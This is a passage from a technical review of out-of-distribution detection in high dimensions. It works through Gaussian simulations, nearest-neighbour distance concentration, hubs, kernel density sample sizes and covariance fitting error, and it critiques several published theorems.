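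Unlike adding dimensions, adding classes increases the overlap. At r = 10 the increase is negligible, as the oracle misranks about 80 pairs in a trillion instead of about 8. At r = 5, the share of OOD data the oracle accepts rises from roughly 0.4% with 10 classes to 4% with 100. The loss from having more classes therefore comes partly from real overlap and partly from a weakness of the score, in proportions that depend on the distance.

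Morteza and Li see support for the simulation in their results on real images, where GEM does worse with CIFAR-100 than with CIFAR-10. This is weak evidence, because the two cases differ in more than the number of classes. The CIFAR-10 network misclassifies 5% of its ID test images and the CIFAR-100 network misclassifies 24%, so the CIFAR-100 network's features probably separate even the known classes less well.

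Comparisons on brain recordings gave mixed results. *The Challenge of Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Motor Imagery BCIs* (2026) compared models trained on two classes of imagined movement with models trained on three. On one dataset, detection was significantly better with two classes, but only for the energy score. On another, three methods did significantly better with three classes, and a third dataset showed no significant differences. These results are only weak evidence against the calculation, which predicts a small effect from adding a third class. At d = 512 and r = 10, it predicts that FPR95 rises from about 16% to 19%. Differences in how well the models learned their tasks could easily hide an effect of that size.

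### Problems with the published explanation

Morteza and Li attribute the effect of dimension to the growing length of Gaussian samples. OOD samples lie farther from the origin as d increases, so Morteza and Li infer that the detector may misclassify these samples as ID.

However, ID samples spread out around their class means by the same amount. The expected squared distance to a given class mean is d + 100 for an OOD point and d for an ID point from that class, so the difference is 100 at every dimension. Moving away from the origin doesn't bring OOD samples closer to the class means on average. Detection deteriorates only because the noise in the squared distances grows with d.

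The paper's formal results concern a different quantity. Morteza and Li remove the logarithm from GEM, which leaves

ES(x) = Σⱼ exp(−½ Mⱼ(x)²),

a number between 0 and k. They define D as the average of ES over ID data minus its average over OOD data, and treat D as a measure of how well GEM separates the two.

Their Theorem 1 gives an upper bound on the average of ES over OOD data and another on D. Both use α, which is half the distance between the OOD mean and a class mean, assumed to be the same for all k classes. The first bound is k times the sum of two terms: the probability that an OOD point lies more than α from the OOD mean, and exp(−α²/2). The second bound is kα. Both bounds are correct, but they are too loose to restrict ES or D in the simulation. With r = 10, α is 5, and OOD points in 100 dimensions lie about 10 units from their own mean. The probability in the first bound is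 therefore almost exactly 1, which makes the bound slightly larger than k, the largest value ES can take. The second bound is 5k, but D can never exceed k. At d = 1,000, the first bound would be useful only if the distance r were more than about 63.

Morteza and Li also derive an exact expression for D in terms of the average of exp(−½|x − ν|²) for a Gaussian point x, where ν is a fixed point at distance γ from the mean of x. They leave this average as a symbol, but it has a simple closed form, 2^(−d/2)·exp(−γ²/4). Substituting it gives

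D = 2^(−d/2) · [1 − k·exp(−r²/4) + (k − 1)·exp(−r²/2)].

D therefore falls by a factor of √2 with every added dimension. At r = 10, it is about 10⁻¹⁵ for d = 100 and 10⁻¹⁵¹ for d = 1,000. The factor 2^(−d/2) appears regardless of how well the detector works, so this decline does not by itself indicate a loss of separation. If the shift is the same in every coordinate, so that r grows as √d, the AUROC of the density score tends to 1 even though D tends to zero.

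This happens because D depends on the scale of the score, whereas AUROC does not. Multiplying ES by 2^(d/2) removes the decline in D without changing how any points are ranked. Keeping the logarithm also removes the decline. With ten classes, the average GEM of ID data exceeds that of OOD data by about 35 at every dimension. So for the same detector, D shrinks by 135 orders of magnitude and the gap in average GEM stays constant, while FPR95 rises from 0.3% to 54%. A difference in averages is informative only when compared with the spread of the scores.

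The average of ES is also an odd summary of high-dimensional data. Most of the average comes from points whose squared distance to their class mean is around d/2, although the typical squared distance is d. At d = 1,000, fewer than one ID point in 10⁴⁰ is that close to its class mean, so a simulation would almost certainly never draw one.

D does not explain the effect of the number of classes well either. Morteza and Li note that D shrinks as k increases, but at r = 10, going from 10 to 100 classes reduces it by only about one part in a billion. Over the same range, FPR95 at d = 512 rises from 31% to 54%.

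The same objection applies to a theorem in *How to Overcome Curse-of-Dimensionality for Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2023) about how separability depends on the number of features, m. The theorem defines separability as the difference between the average ID density at ID points and at OOD points. A density is a probability per unit of volume, so its value depends on the units of the features. Multiplying all m features by 10 divides the difference by 10ᵐ without changing any ranking of the points.

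### What a fair simulation holds fixed

As in the two-Gaussian model, whether FPR95 rises or falls as d grows can depend entirely on how the shift changes with d. In the ten-class simulation, FPR95 is about 83% at d = 100 and r = 5. Increasing d to 1,000 raises it to 92% if r stays at 5, but lowers it to below 1% if the shift per coordinate stays the same, because r then grows to 15.8.

In the neighbouring field of two-sample testing, a test decides whether two sets of points come from the same distribution. Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014), in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*, discuss earlier papers that compared a Gaussian centred at the origin with one centred elsewhere. The test's power (its probability of detecting a real difference) fell quickly with dimension in experiments where the second mean was (1, 0, 0, …, 0), but dimension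 hardly mattered where it was (1, 1, 1, …, 1). None of the papers justified the choice of mean. Reddi and colleagues point out that, depending on the shift chosen, power can rise, stay flat or fall as dimension grows.

Reddi and colleagues propose keeping the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence constant as dimension increases. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio of two densities, over points drawn from the first. For two Gaussians with identity covariance, it equals r²/2, where r is the distance between their means, so keeping it constant keeps that distance constant. When they tested Gaussians under this rule, the power of a popular kernel-based test fell with dimension at every kernel width they tried.

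For OOD detection, holding the oracle's AUROC fixed seems better than holding the KL divergence fixed. The choice makes no difference in the two-Gaussian model, because a constant r keeps both constant, but in other cases the KL divergence can be a poor guide to overlap. Suppose 1% of OOD points fall where ID data never occur, and the other 99% follow the ID distribution exactly. The KL divergence of the OOD data from the ID data is infinite, yet the oracle's AUROC is only 0.505. AUROC is also on the same scale as the detector's result.

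Even with r fixed, other properties of the shift can change. In Morteza and Li's simulation with ten classes, each class mean has 10 non-zero coordinates of 3.16 at d = 100 and 100 non-zero coordinates of 1 at d = 1,000. This doesn't affect GEM, which treats all directions alike. But a score based on the largest coordinate would get worse partly because the shift is spread over more coordinates, and on the plot the whole decline would look like an effect of dimension.

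Whatever the simulation holds fixed, the results should include the oracle's performance next to the detector's, so that readers can tell overlap between the densities from a weakness of the score. This takes almost no extra work, since the researcher already knows both densities. Balachandran makes a similar comparison on real features by training a linear classifier on labelled ID and OOD data and subtracting the AUROC of the best one-class detector from the classifier's. The gap is close to zero for easy OOD data and typically between 0.02 and 0.10 when the OOD data resemble the ID data. As with the linear "Oracle" of Li and colleagues, the classifier's AUROC is only a lower bound on the true oracle's, so the real gap could be larger.

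Sample size needs a separate experiment because a detector that estimates its means and covariance from a fixed number of points has fewer points per dimension as d grows. Its curve therefore combines estimation error with the noise from added coordinates. Morteza and Li avoid estimation error by giving the detector the true parameters. To study both effects, one can run the exact detector first and then vary the number of training points at each dimension.

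### Two simulations from 2026

In *ASK-NN*, Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev (2026) compare 250 points from a standard Gaussian with 250 points from a Gaussian shifted by δ/√d in every coordinate, so the distance between the means is δ whatever the dimension d. They vary d from 2 to 2,500 and δ from 0.05 to 50. Their test counts how often the nearest neighbours of points in a reference sample also belong to that sample. It detects shifts of the mean, but less often than a kernel-based test or Hotelling's T², a classical test for a difference in means.

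This is an easier problem than detecting single OOD inputs. With 250 points in each group, a shift of 1 is about 11 times as large as the noise in the difference between the two group averages, measured along the shift. The sample size stays at 250 per group at every dimension, so estimation error grows with dimension. The standard form of Hotelling's test, for example, has to invert a covariance matrix, which is impossible with 500 points in more than 498 dimensions.

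A second experiment in the same paper changes the spread of the data instead of the mean, with a fixed difference per coordinate. The KL divergence grows in proportion to d, so the problem gets easier. The new test remains powerful at all dimensions, which is less impressive than it would be with a fixed total difference. An older nearest-neighbour test, which treats the two samples symmetrically, loses almost all its power as d grows, even though the distributions move further apart.

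Kim and colleagues test up to 15,000 dimensions, but with a fitted density. They train normalizing flows on 10,000 points from one Gaussian, then test them on a second Gaussian with a different mean. A normalizing flow is a neural network that transforms the data into a standard Gaussian, which provides a density for every input. AUROC falls towards 0.5 as dimension increases. When the means are further apart, one type of flow deteriorates sharply between 1,000 and 5,000 dimensions, but the decline begins at 50 when they are closer.

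The set-up appears to be the opposite of Morteza and Li's, so the decline should not be read as confirming their result. The paper gives each mean as a single number, such as 10 or 7.5, which suggests that every coordinate has the same shift. The total shift would then grow as √d, and a score based on the exact density would improve with dimension. Swapping the means of the ID and OOD data gave an AUROC of 1 in most cases, whereas a swap makes no difference with exact densities and equal covariances. So the decline must come from the fitted flows. Kim and colleagues do not attribute it to dimension alone, because it disappeared when they replaced the ReLU-like activation function in the networks with a hyperbolic tangent, and they did not see it in real data.

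## Why nearest-neighbour distances lose contrast

A k-nearest-neighbour (k-NN) detector scores an input by its distance to the k-th closest training point and does not need a formula for the ID density. It may work well even where distances concentrate, leaving the nearest training point hardly nearer than any other. This concentration is a common objection to k-NN detectors, but it occurs only under a condition that some high-dimensional data do not meet.

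### The theorem and its condition

Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues (1999), in *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?*, were interested in database searches, such as finding the stored image most similar to a given one. Their theorem concerns a query point and n independent data points from one distribution. Let D be the distance from the query to a random data point. If, for some fixed power p > 0,

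Var(Dᵖ) / (E[Dᵖ])² → 0

as the dimension grows, then the ratio of the farthest distance to the nearest tends to 1. More precisely, for any ε > 0, the probability that the farthest point is at most 1 + ε times as far away as the nearest tends to 1.

Dividing Dᵖ by its mean gives a quantity with mean 1. The condition makes its variance approach zero as the dimension grows, so the quantity is almost always close to 1. Because n stays fixed, this holds for all n points at once, including the nearest and the farthest.

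For the standard Gaussian, the difference between two random points has variance 2 in each coordinate. Their squared distance has mean 2d and variance 8d, so its relative variance (the ratio in the theorem, with p = 2) is 8d/(2d)² = 2/d. For a query at distance √d from the centre, the table also gives typical distances to the nearest and farthest of 1,000 data points.

| Dimension d | Relative variance | Nearest | Farthest | Ratio |
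|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.06 | 4.8 | about 80 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 11.4 | 16.9 | 1.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.0002 | 138.7 | 144.2 | 1.04 |

The ratio falls sharply because all the distances grow while the difference between the farthest and nearest stays about the same. That difference is 4.7 in two dimensions and about 5.5 in the other two cases.

More data would not restore the ratio, because at d = 100 only about one pair of points in 10¹⁵ is less than half the typical distance apart.

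The contrast between the nearest and farthest points falls sharply within the first ten dimensions. Beyer and colleagues simulated a million points with independent, uniformly distributed coordinates and averaged the ratio of the farthest distance to the nearest over 1,000 queries. The ratio was around 10⁷ in one dimension and six orders of magnitude smaller in ten. In twenty dimensions, the farthest point was only four times as far away as the nearest.

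### Data that keep their contrast

Later papers sometimes leave out the condition. For example, *How to Overcome Curse-of-Dimensionality for Out-of-Distribution Detection?* presents vanishing contrast as a general property of high-dimensional spaces. But Beyer and colleagues gave counterexamples. If all coordinates are copies of one another, the data lie on a line, and the search stays one-dimensional however many copies there are. In one of their simulations, every coordinate was a combination of the same two random numbers, and the ratio was about as large at 100 dimensions as for two-dimensional data.

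For Gaussian data with correlated coordinates, the relative variance can be worked out from the variances λ₁, λ₂, … of the principal components. It equals 2/d_eff, where

d_eff = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ².

This "effective dimension" equals d when all the variances are equal and 1 when one component has all the variance. For the Brownian bridge, whose variances fall as 1/k², it is about 2.5 no matter how finely one samples the curve.

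The effective dimension can also grow without limit but very slowly. Beyer and colleagues mention independent coordinates with variances 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. These data satisfy the theorem's condition, so contrast eventually vanishes. But 10,000 such coordinates have an effective dimension of only 58, and a million have 126.

In *When Is ‘Nearest Neighbor’ Meaningful*, Durrant and Kabán proved a converse result, that if the ratio of farthest to nearest distance tends to 1, the relative variance must tend to 0. A data distribution whose relative variance stays above zero therefore keeps its contrast in any number of dimensions. Their theorem assumes a sample large enough for the mean of Dᵖ to lie between its smallest and largest values in the sample. The proof also relies on the unstated assumption that extremely rare, extremely large distances do not dominate the variance, which holds for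 Gaussian data.

They apply the converse to factor models, in which each coordinate is a combination of a few shared factors plus independent noise. Suppose there is a single factor, both it and the noise are Gaussian with variance 1, and a fraction f of the coordinates contain the factor while the rest are pure noise. As the number of coordinates grows, the relative variance tends to 2f²/(1 + f)². If every coordinate contains the factor, this limit is 0.5, the value for four independent coordinates. If one in ten does, it is 0.017, the value for 121 independent coordinates. If the number of coordinates with the factor stays fixed while pure-noise coordinates are added, the relative variance tends to 0 and the distances concentrate.

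Durrant and Kabán also argue that data can have many factors without their distances concentrating. In their example, each coordinate depends on up to 1,000 independent factors with random coefficients between 0 and 3. Because all the coefficients are positive, about three quarters of the variance lies along a single direction, and the effective dimension is only about 1.8. The example therefore doesn't show that data can vary substantially in many directions and still keep their contrast.

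Real datasets differ widely in contrast. Durrant and Kabán found that, for each of 25 tumour samples with 9,857 gene-expression measurements, the squared distances to half of the other samples were within 1.67 times the squared distance to the nearest neighbour. Distances between 1,740 conference papers, recorded as counts of 13,649 words, were much more spread out, even though this data had more dimensions. Part of the difference probably comes from sample size, because a close neighbour is more likely in a larger collection.

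### Low contrast does not prevent detection

A database search finds the stored point closest to the query. A detector only has to test whether the query's nearest-neighbour distance is larger than usual, and computing the same distance for ID inputs shows what is usual. Detection therefore depends on the gap between ID and OOD distances relative to how much each varies from input to input. The ratio of the farthest to the nearest training-point distance doesn't measure this.

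In the two-Gaussian model, the squared distance from an input x to a training point y is

|x|² + |y|² − 2x·y.

The squared distance from an input x to a training point, averaged over training points, is |x|² + d. The k-th nearest point is closer than average, but by nearly the same amount for every input. If k is large enough that chance has little effect, ranking inputs by k-NN distance gives almost the same order as ranking them by their length |x|, as the density score does.

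The following table gives the distance to the 50th nearest of 50,000 training points, using normal approximations with a correction for skewness.

| Case | ID distance (mean ± s.d.) | OOD distance (mean ± s.d.) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| d = 100, shift of 5 | 11.5 ± 0.5 | 12.3 ± 0.6 | 0.87 |
| d = 10,000, shift of 5 | 138.7 ± 0.5 | 138.8 ± 0.5 | 0.55 |
| d = 10,000, shift of 50 | 138.7 ± 0.5 | 147.3 ± 0.6 | ≈ 1 |

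Both cases with 10,000 dimensions have the same training data, so both lose almost all contrast. Yet detection is close to chance with a shift of 5 and almost perfect with a shift of 50, where the OOD distances are still only 6% larger than the in-distribution distances. The k-NN detector also matches the AUROCs of the exact density score, so distance concentration doesn't make detection worse here beyond the effect of the noise already present in the density score.

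Beyer and colleagues note that nearest-neighbour search remains meaningful in high-dimensional clustered data if the query is sure to fall inside a cluster, because that cluster is then clearly closer than the others. If the query falls outside every cluster, all the clusters may be about equally far away, which makes the choice of the nearest arbitrary. Search fails in that case, but an out-of-distribution detector can still flag the input because no cluster is close.

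Low contrast makes the detector sensitive to small changes of scale. At d = 10,000, raising the standard deviation of every coordinate of an ID input by 1% increases its expected squared length by about 200, while a shift of 10 increases it by only 100. If a camera's sensor becomes slightly noisier, its ID images could therefore trigger more alarms than the inputs the detector should catch.

### Relevant and irrelevant coordinates

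Zimek, Schubert and Kriegel (2012) complain in *A survey on unsupervised outlier detection in high-dimensional numerical data* that writers call both distance concentration and irrelevant coordinates the "curse of dimensionality" without distinguishing them. Houle, Kriegel and colleagues (2010) had separated the two by simulation in *Can Shared-Neighbor Distances Defeat the Curse of Dimensionality?*

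Houle and colleagues generated 10,000 points in 100 clusters and increased the dimension from 10 to 640. A coordinate is relevant to a cluster if the cluster's points follow a normal distribution with its own mean and spread in that coordinate. In an irrelevant coordinate, the values are uniform noise between 0 and 1. The researchers used each point as a query, ranked the others by distance and calculated an AUC, which here is the probability that a random point from the query's own cluster ranks ahead of a random point from another cluster.

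One study used six series of datasets, including one in which all coordinates were relevant and one in which only the first ten were. Contrast fell with dimension in both. At 640 dimensions, the clusters were still easy to separate when all coordinates were relevant, but the average AUC was below 0.6 when only ten were.

A rough calculation explains the difference, assuming that the cluster means and spreads are uniform over the ranges Houle and colleagues chose. Each relevant coordinate increases the squared distance to points in other clusters by about 0.06 on average, relative to points in the same cluster. Ten relevant coordinates add 0.6, while the noise from the 630 irrelevant ones has a standard deviation of 4.6. With 640 relevant coordinates, the gap in squared distance grows to about 40, while the standard deviation of the noise grows only to about 18.

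The clusters here stand in for ID and OOD data, and only the relevant coordinates add to the shift between them. Separability depends on the size of that shift relative to the noise from all the coordinates in the distance. Houle and colleagues conclude that separability may depend on the number of relevant coordinates instead of the total, which is a little too simple, because the ranking was poor at 640 dimensions even though the ten relevant coordinates were still there.

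Comparing points by how many nearest neighbours they share considerably improved the rankings when the original distances already partly separated the clusters. It did not produce good rankings for the series with ten relevant coordinates, because the neighbour lists were then mostly random.

In *The Curse Revisited*, Vandaele, Kang and colleagues derive conditions under which noisy data are likely to keep their true neighbours even though distances concentrate. Beyond a certain point, the neighbours become random. In their experiments, common methods for recovering low-dimensional structure began to fail at the same point.

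### Hubs

High-dimensional data can also have hubs, which are training points that appear among the nearest neighbours of many other points. The squared distance from an input x to a training point y is |x|² + |y|² − 2x·y, so a small |y|² reduces the distance to every input, whatever its direction. In a standard Gaussian with a large number of dimensions d, |y|² has a standard deviation of √(2d) and 2x·y has one of about 2√d. Because these are similar in size, a training point slightly closer to the centre than the others is much more likely to be a nearest neighbour.

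Suppose 50,000 ID inputs each list their 50 nearest neighbours among 50,000 training points from the same high-dimensional Gaussian. The average training point appears in 50 lists. Treating the squared distances as normal, one finds that:

- a training point of typical length appears in only about four lists;
- the 50 training points closest to the centre appear in more than 2,700 lists each;
- more than a quarter of the training points appear in none.

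These figures do not depend on d once d is large. In two dimensions, by contrast, an input's neighbours surround it, and most training points appear in roughly 50 lists.

The k-NN score then largely measures distance to a small group of points near the centre. This does little harm for a single Gaussian, because the density score also measures distance from the centre. But relying on a few points makes the detector fragile when k is small. With k = 1, one corrupted training example that happens to be a hub can set the score of thousands of inputs. Removing that example hardly changes the distance when k = 50, because the 51st neighbour becomes the 50th.

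Many k-NN detectors first rescale every feature vector to length 1, as *How to Overcome Curse-of-Dimensionality for Out-of-Distribution Detection?* does. In this model, rescaling removes the hubs because all training points then have the same length. But it also removes the signal, because the rescaled training points have no preferred direction and the k-NN distance therefore has the same distribution for every input. Averaged over training sets, the AUROC is exactly 0.5 for a shift of any size. Rescaling makes sense only if direction carries information, for example because a network places different classes in different directions.

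### The k-NN density estimate and its error bound

One can turn a k-NN distance into an estimate of the ID density. If the k-th nearest of N training points is at distance r_k, a ball of that radius around the input contains roughly a fraction k/N of the ID probability. Dividing by the ball's volume V gives a density, and the usual formula is

p̂(x) = (k − 1) / (N·V(r_k)).

Since the volume increases with r_k, ranking inputs by this estimate is the same as ranking them by k-NN distance.

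Ghosal, Sun and Li use the estimate in *How to Overcome Curse-of-Dimensionality for Out-of-Distribution Detection?* to argue that k-NN detection deteriorates with the number of features, m. They divide the feature space into a region where the ID density is at least some λ and a region where it is lower. Let Δ(m) be the average true density in the high-density region minus the average in the low-density one, and let Δ̂(m) be the same difference for the estimated density. Their Theorem 4.1 is

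Δ̂(m) ≥ Δ(m) − O( (k/N)^(1/m) + k^(−1/2) ).

The term k^(−1/2) reflects chance variation in how many training points land in the ball, and it shrinks as k grows. The term (k/N)^(1/m) reflects the size of the ball, which may be so large that the density varies inside it. For k = 10 and N = 50,000, this second term is 0.014 with two features, 0.43 with ten and 0.92 with a hundred.

The paper's example is a set of 50,000 points in a 2,048-dimensional cube with edges of length 1. By the theorem's formula, (k/N)^(1/m), a smaller cube that contains ten of the points must have edges of length (10/50,000)^(1/2,048) = 0.9958, so the ten "nearest" neighbours span almost the full range of every coordinate.

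The example assumes that the data fill the cube evenly. If they varied in only ten directions and filled a ten-dimensional cube, edges of 0.43 would be enough, regardless of how many coordinates each point had. With two directions, edges of 0.014 would be enough. The relevant m for real features may therefore be much smaller than the length of the feature vector.

The theorem gives only a lower bound on Δ̂, so it does not prove that detection gets worse. As m grows, the subtracted term rises towards a constant. Once that term exceeds Δ, the bound is negative and compatible with good or bad detection. Ghosal and colleagues say that Δ̂ is then likely to go to zero, but showing this would require an upper bound.

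There are further gaps between the theorem and OOD detection:

- No OOD distribution appears in it. The proof averages over the low-density region using the ID density, so it compares common ID points with rare ones.
- The O(·) conceals a factor of one divided by the ID probability of the smaller region. If 5% of ID data fall in the low-density region, this multiplies the error by 20.
- The error bound comes from another paper on k-NN density estimation, and the proof does not show that its constants stay the same as m grows.

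A detector can rank inputs well without estimating their density accurately. In the Gaussian example with d = 10,000, k = 50 and N = 50,000, the ball around a typical ID input reaches into regions where the density is far lower than at the input, so the estimated density is too low by a factor of roughly 10¹⁴⁰⁰. But the estimate is also too low for OOD inputs, and the detector still has almost the same AUROC as one that uses the exact density.

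### Outliers that separate perfectly

*DOD* (Lee and Jeon, 2025) appears to reach the opposite conclusion. It presents a method, "distance of distances", that separates outliers perfectly from the other data as dimension grows. The method looks for outliers within a sample of n points instead of testing new inputs one at a time.

It starts from the distances D_ij between all pairs of points. For points i and j, it then compares their distances to every other point:

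δ_ij = √( Σₖ (D_ik − D_jk)² ), where k runs over all points except i and j.

Two points with a small δ_ij have similar distances to each of the other points in the sample. The score of point i is the Euclidean distance between its row of δ values and a typical row, which consists of the median of each column. Outliers must be a minority so that the medians represent normal points.

Lee and Jeon prove that, with n fixed and the dimension tending to infinity, the probability that every outlier scores higher than every normal point tends to 1. Concentration helps here because the distances between normal points all approach √(2d) if each coordinate has variance 1, so an outlier stands out if its distances approach a different value.

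The result assumes that the squared difference between the outlier mean and the normal mean, averaged over coordinates, approaches a constant δ² as d grows. If δ² is positive, the total shift between the means grows as √d, and the ordinary density score also approaches an AUROC of 1. With δ = 0.5 and d = 10,000, normal points are about 141 from each other and outliers are about 150 from normal points, while these distances vary by only about 1. If the total shift stays fixed as d grows, δ² is zero, and so is the guaranteed margin unless the outliers also have a different average variance.

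A difference in variance can be enough to separate outliers from normal points, even when their means are the same. If the outliers vary less, they can be closer to the normal points than the normal points are to each other. A k-NN detector would then rank the outliers as especially normal, whereas distance of distances detects unusually small distances as well as unusually large ones.

Lee and Jeon's corollary omits an exception. If the sample contains a single outlier whose variance is smaller than that of the normal points by exactly δ², its distances approach the same value as the normal points' distances. Lee and Jeon's formula for the margin then gives zero.

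## Estimating a density from too few samples

Most of the Gaussian calculations so far used the exact ID distribution. In practice, a detector has to estimate it from training data, and the amount of data needed depends on the assumptions made about the distribution's shape. An estimator that assumes only smoothness needs an enormous number of samples beyond about ten dimensions. Fitting a Gaussian takes far fewer, but still several times the number of dimensions.

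### Kernel density estimation

Kernel density estimation (KDE) places a small bump on every training point and adds the bumps up, as Silverman (1986), in *Density Estimation for Statistics and Data Analysis*, describes it. With n training points xᵢ in d dimensions, the estimate is

p̂(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ h^(−d) K((x − xᵢ)/h),

where K is the shape of the bump, often a Gaussian, and the bandwidth h is its width. Narrow bumps produce spurious peaks at individual training points, and wide ones blur the real structure.

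The lecture notes *Kernel Density Estimation* derive the bandwidth h that best balances blurring against chance variation in the sample. For a density with bounded second derivatives, blurring causes an error of order h², and chance variation has a variance of order 1/(n·h^d). Halving the bandwidth in ten dimensions therefore multiplies the variance by about a thousand. The total squared error is smallest when h shrinks as n^(−1/(4+d)), and it then falls as n^(−4/(4+d)). The notes also prove that no other estimator achieves a faster rate for every density this smooth. At this rate, halving the squared error takes 2.4 times as much data in one dimension, 11 times in ten and 67 million times in a hundred.

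Silverman's book is also the origin of a much-quoted table of sample sizes. The task is to estimate a standard Gaussian at its peak, with Gaussian bumps of the best width, so that the mean squared error is below 0.1 relative to the squared density. In this case the relative error has an exact formula. With u = h², it is

((1 + u)^(−d/2) − 1)² + (1/n)·[(u(2 + u))^(−d/2) − (1 + u)^(−d)].

Minimising over u reproduces the table's best-known entries, which are 4 points in one dimension and about 842,000 in ten. The last column below gives the results of the same calculation at a distance of √d from the centre, where most of the data are.

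| Dimension d | Points needed at the peak | Points needed at distance √d |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 19 | 8 |
| 5 | 768 | 115 |
| 10 | 842,000 | 7,400 |
| 20 | 19 trillion | 120 million |

The density is particularly hard to estimate at its peak, because it falls away in every direction and blurring always lowers the estimate. At distance √d from the centre, the density curves upwards along the line to the centre and downwards across it, and the two effects largely cancel. The last column is more relevant for a detector, but its values still grow exponentially.

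Other criteria give different sample sizes. In online course notes, Karl B. Gregory calculates that matching the accuracy of 100 points in one dimension takes about 63,000 points in eight dimensions. That is a 631-fold increase, whereas Silverman's criterion gives a more than 10,000-fold increase over the same range. Gregory compares only the convergence rates and ignores their constants. Scott and Wand (1991), in *Feasibility of Multivariate Density Estimates*, found that measuring absolute instead of squared error substantially reduces the required sample, and they give an example of a KDE in ten dimensions.

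### What smoothness and structure change

Stronger assumptions improve the rate. If the density has β bounded derivatives, the squared error can fall as n^(−2β/(2β+d)). In ten dimensions, halving the error then takes 11 times as much data for β = 2 but only 2.8 times for β = 10. Using the extra smoothness requires bumps that are negative in places, so the estimated density can be negative too. It is also hard to know whether a real distribution is that smooth.

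Low intrinsic dimension can help more. If the data lie on a known m-dimensional surface, one can estimate the density along that surface, so the rate depends on m instead of d. Scott and Wand suggest that the curse of dimensionality comes as much from data that don't fill the space as from sparse data. But data that don't fill the space may not have an ordinary density. The notes give the example of points on a circle in the plane, which has no area. The probability per unit of area is therefore infinite on the circle, and the usual error measure makes no sense.

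The notes solve this by keeping h fixed and estimating the blurred density instead of the true one. The random error then falls roughly as 1/√n, although its size still depends on d.

Blurring may not matter for detection, because a detector only has to rank inputs. A blurred standard Gaussian is a wider Gaussian with the same centre, so it ranks all points in the same order as the original. With 10,000 training points in 100 dimensions and a bandwidth of 10, the random error in the blurred density is around 0.1%, while the blurred density varies by about 7% between typical ID points. This KDE therefore ranks inputs almost as well as the true density does, even though it is useless as an estimate of that density.

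The same bandwidth fails when the ID data have several classes. In Morteza and Li's simulation, the class means are 14 units apart and the OOD data lie between them. Bumps with a standard deviation of 10 merge the classes into one hill that peaks near the OOD mean, so the KDE gives the OOD data a higher density than the ID data. The KDE needs narrower bumps to keep the classes apart. In *Kernel Density Estimators in Large Dimensions*, Biroli and Mézard (2024) study sample sizes that grow exponentially with d and find three regimes, depending on the bandwidth. When the bumps are narrow enough, a few training points dominate the estimate, and the KDE behaves much like a nearest-neighbour score.

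### Why a fitted Gaussian fits its training points too closely

Assuming a Gaussian shape leaves only a mean and a covariance matrix to estimate. *Minimax density estimation for growing dimension* (2017) contrasts the n^(−4/(4+d)) rate with an error of order d/n for estimators that assume a parametric form. The d/n error falls much faster as n grows, but it is still not small for neural network features. With 2,000 features and 5,000 training points, d/n is 0.4.

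Let x̄ be the mean of the n training points and S their covariance matrix, calculated with a divisor of n. The average squared Mahalanobis distance of the training points is

(1/n) Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)ᵀ S⁻¹ (xᵢ − x̄) = tr(S⁻¹S) = d.

Each term in the sum equals tr(S⁻¹(xᵢ − x̄)(xᵢ − x̄)ᵀ), where the trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The products (xᵢ − x̄)(xᵢ − x̄)ᵀ average to S, so the result is exactly d for any data, Gaussian or not, provided S has an inverse.

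A fresh ID point x had no influence on x̄ or S. If the true covariance is Σ, the difference x − x̄ has covariance (1 + 1/n)Σ, because x̄ has a sampling error of its own. For Gaussian data, nS follows a Wishart distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, independent of x − x̄, and the average of S⁻¹ is Σ⁻¹·n/(n − d − 2). The expected squared distance is therefore

d · (1 + 1/n) · n/(n − d − 2) = d(n + 1)/(n − d − 2).

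For d = 2,000 and n = 5,000, this is 3,336, compared with 2,000 for the training points. Taking square roots gives distances of about 58 and 45.

The difference comes from directions in which the training points happen to vary little. Suppose the true variance is 1 in every direction. With these values of d and n, the variances along the principal components of the training data range from about 0.14 to 2.7. Fresh points still have a variance of 1 in the direction with an estimated variance of 0.14, so that direction adds about 7 to their squared distance on average, instead of 1. Directions with overestimated variances contribute too little, but inverting the covariance matrix gives more weight to the underestimated ones.

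This can ruin a threshold. The squared distances of the training points have a standard deviation of only about 49, so a threshold that accepts 95% of them lies near 2,080. Fresh ID points average 3,336 with a standard deviation of 136, and practically all of them exceed the threshold. Choosing the threshold on held-out ID data solves this problem. So does correcting the training distances. If a training point has squared distance t, its squared distance from a Gaussian fitted to the other n − 1 points is

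n·t/(n − 1 − t),

which takes no refitting. For t = 2,000 and n = 5,000, it gives 3,334.

### What the fitting error does to AUROC

Inflation by itself does not reduce AUROC, because it raises the distances of ID and OOD inputs alike. AUROC falls because the fitted matrix weights the directions unevenly, and the uneven weights add more noise than signal. Let c = d/n. In large samples, with a true variance of 1 in every direction, the inverse of the estimated variance averages 1/(1 − c) across directions, and its square averages 1/(1 − c)³. A shift of length r therefore raises the expected squared distance by r²/(1 − c), while the variance of the squared distance grows by a factor of 1/(1 − c)³. Putting both into the earlier formula for the density score gives

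AUROC ≈ Φ( √(1 − d/n) · r²/(2√(d + r²)) ).

The fitting error only introduces the factor √(1 − d/n). The table applies the formulas to 2,000 dimensions and a shift of 8, using root-mean-square distances.

| Training points n | Training distance | Fresh ID distance | OOD distance | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 44.7 | 100.2 | 101.8 | 0.62 |
| 5,000 | 44.7 | 57.8 | 58.7 | 0.71 |
| 20,000 | 44.7 | 47.1 | 47.9 | 0.75 |
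| 50,000 | 44.7 | 45.6 | 46.4 | 0.755 |
| Exact parameters | – | 44.7 | 45.4 | 0.76 |

More data can restore the AUROC to at most 0.76. The rest of the loss occurs because the direction of the shift is unknown. An AUROC of 0.95 requires a shift of 18.9 with 2,500 training points, 14.1 with 5,000 and 12.4 with exact parameters.

### The simulations of Maciejewski, Walkowiak and Szyc

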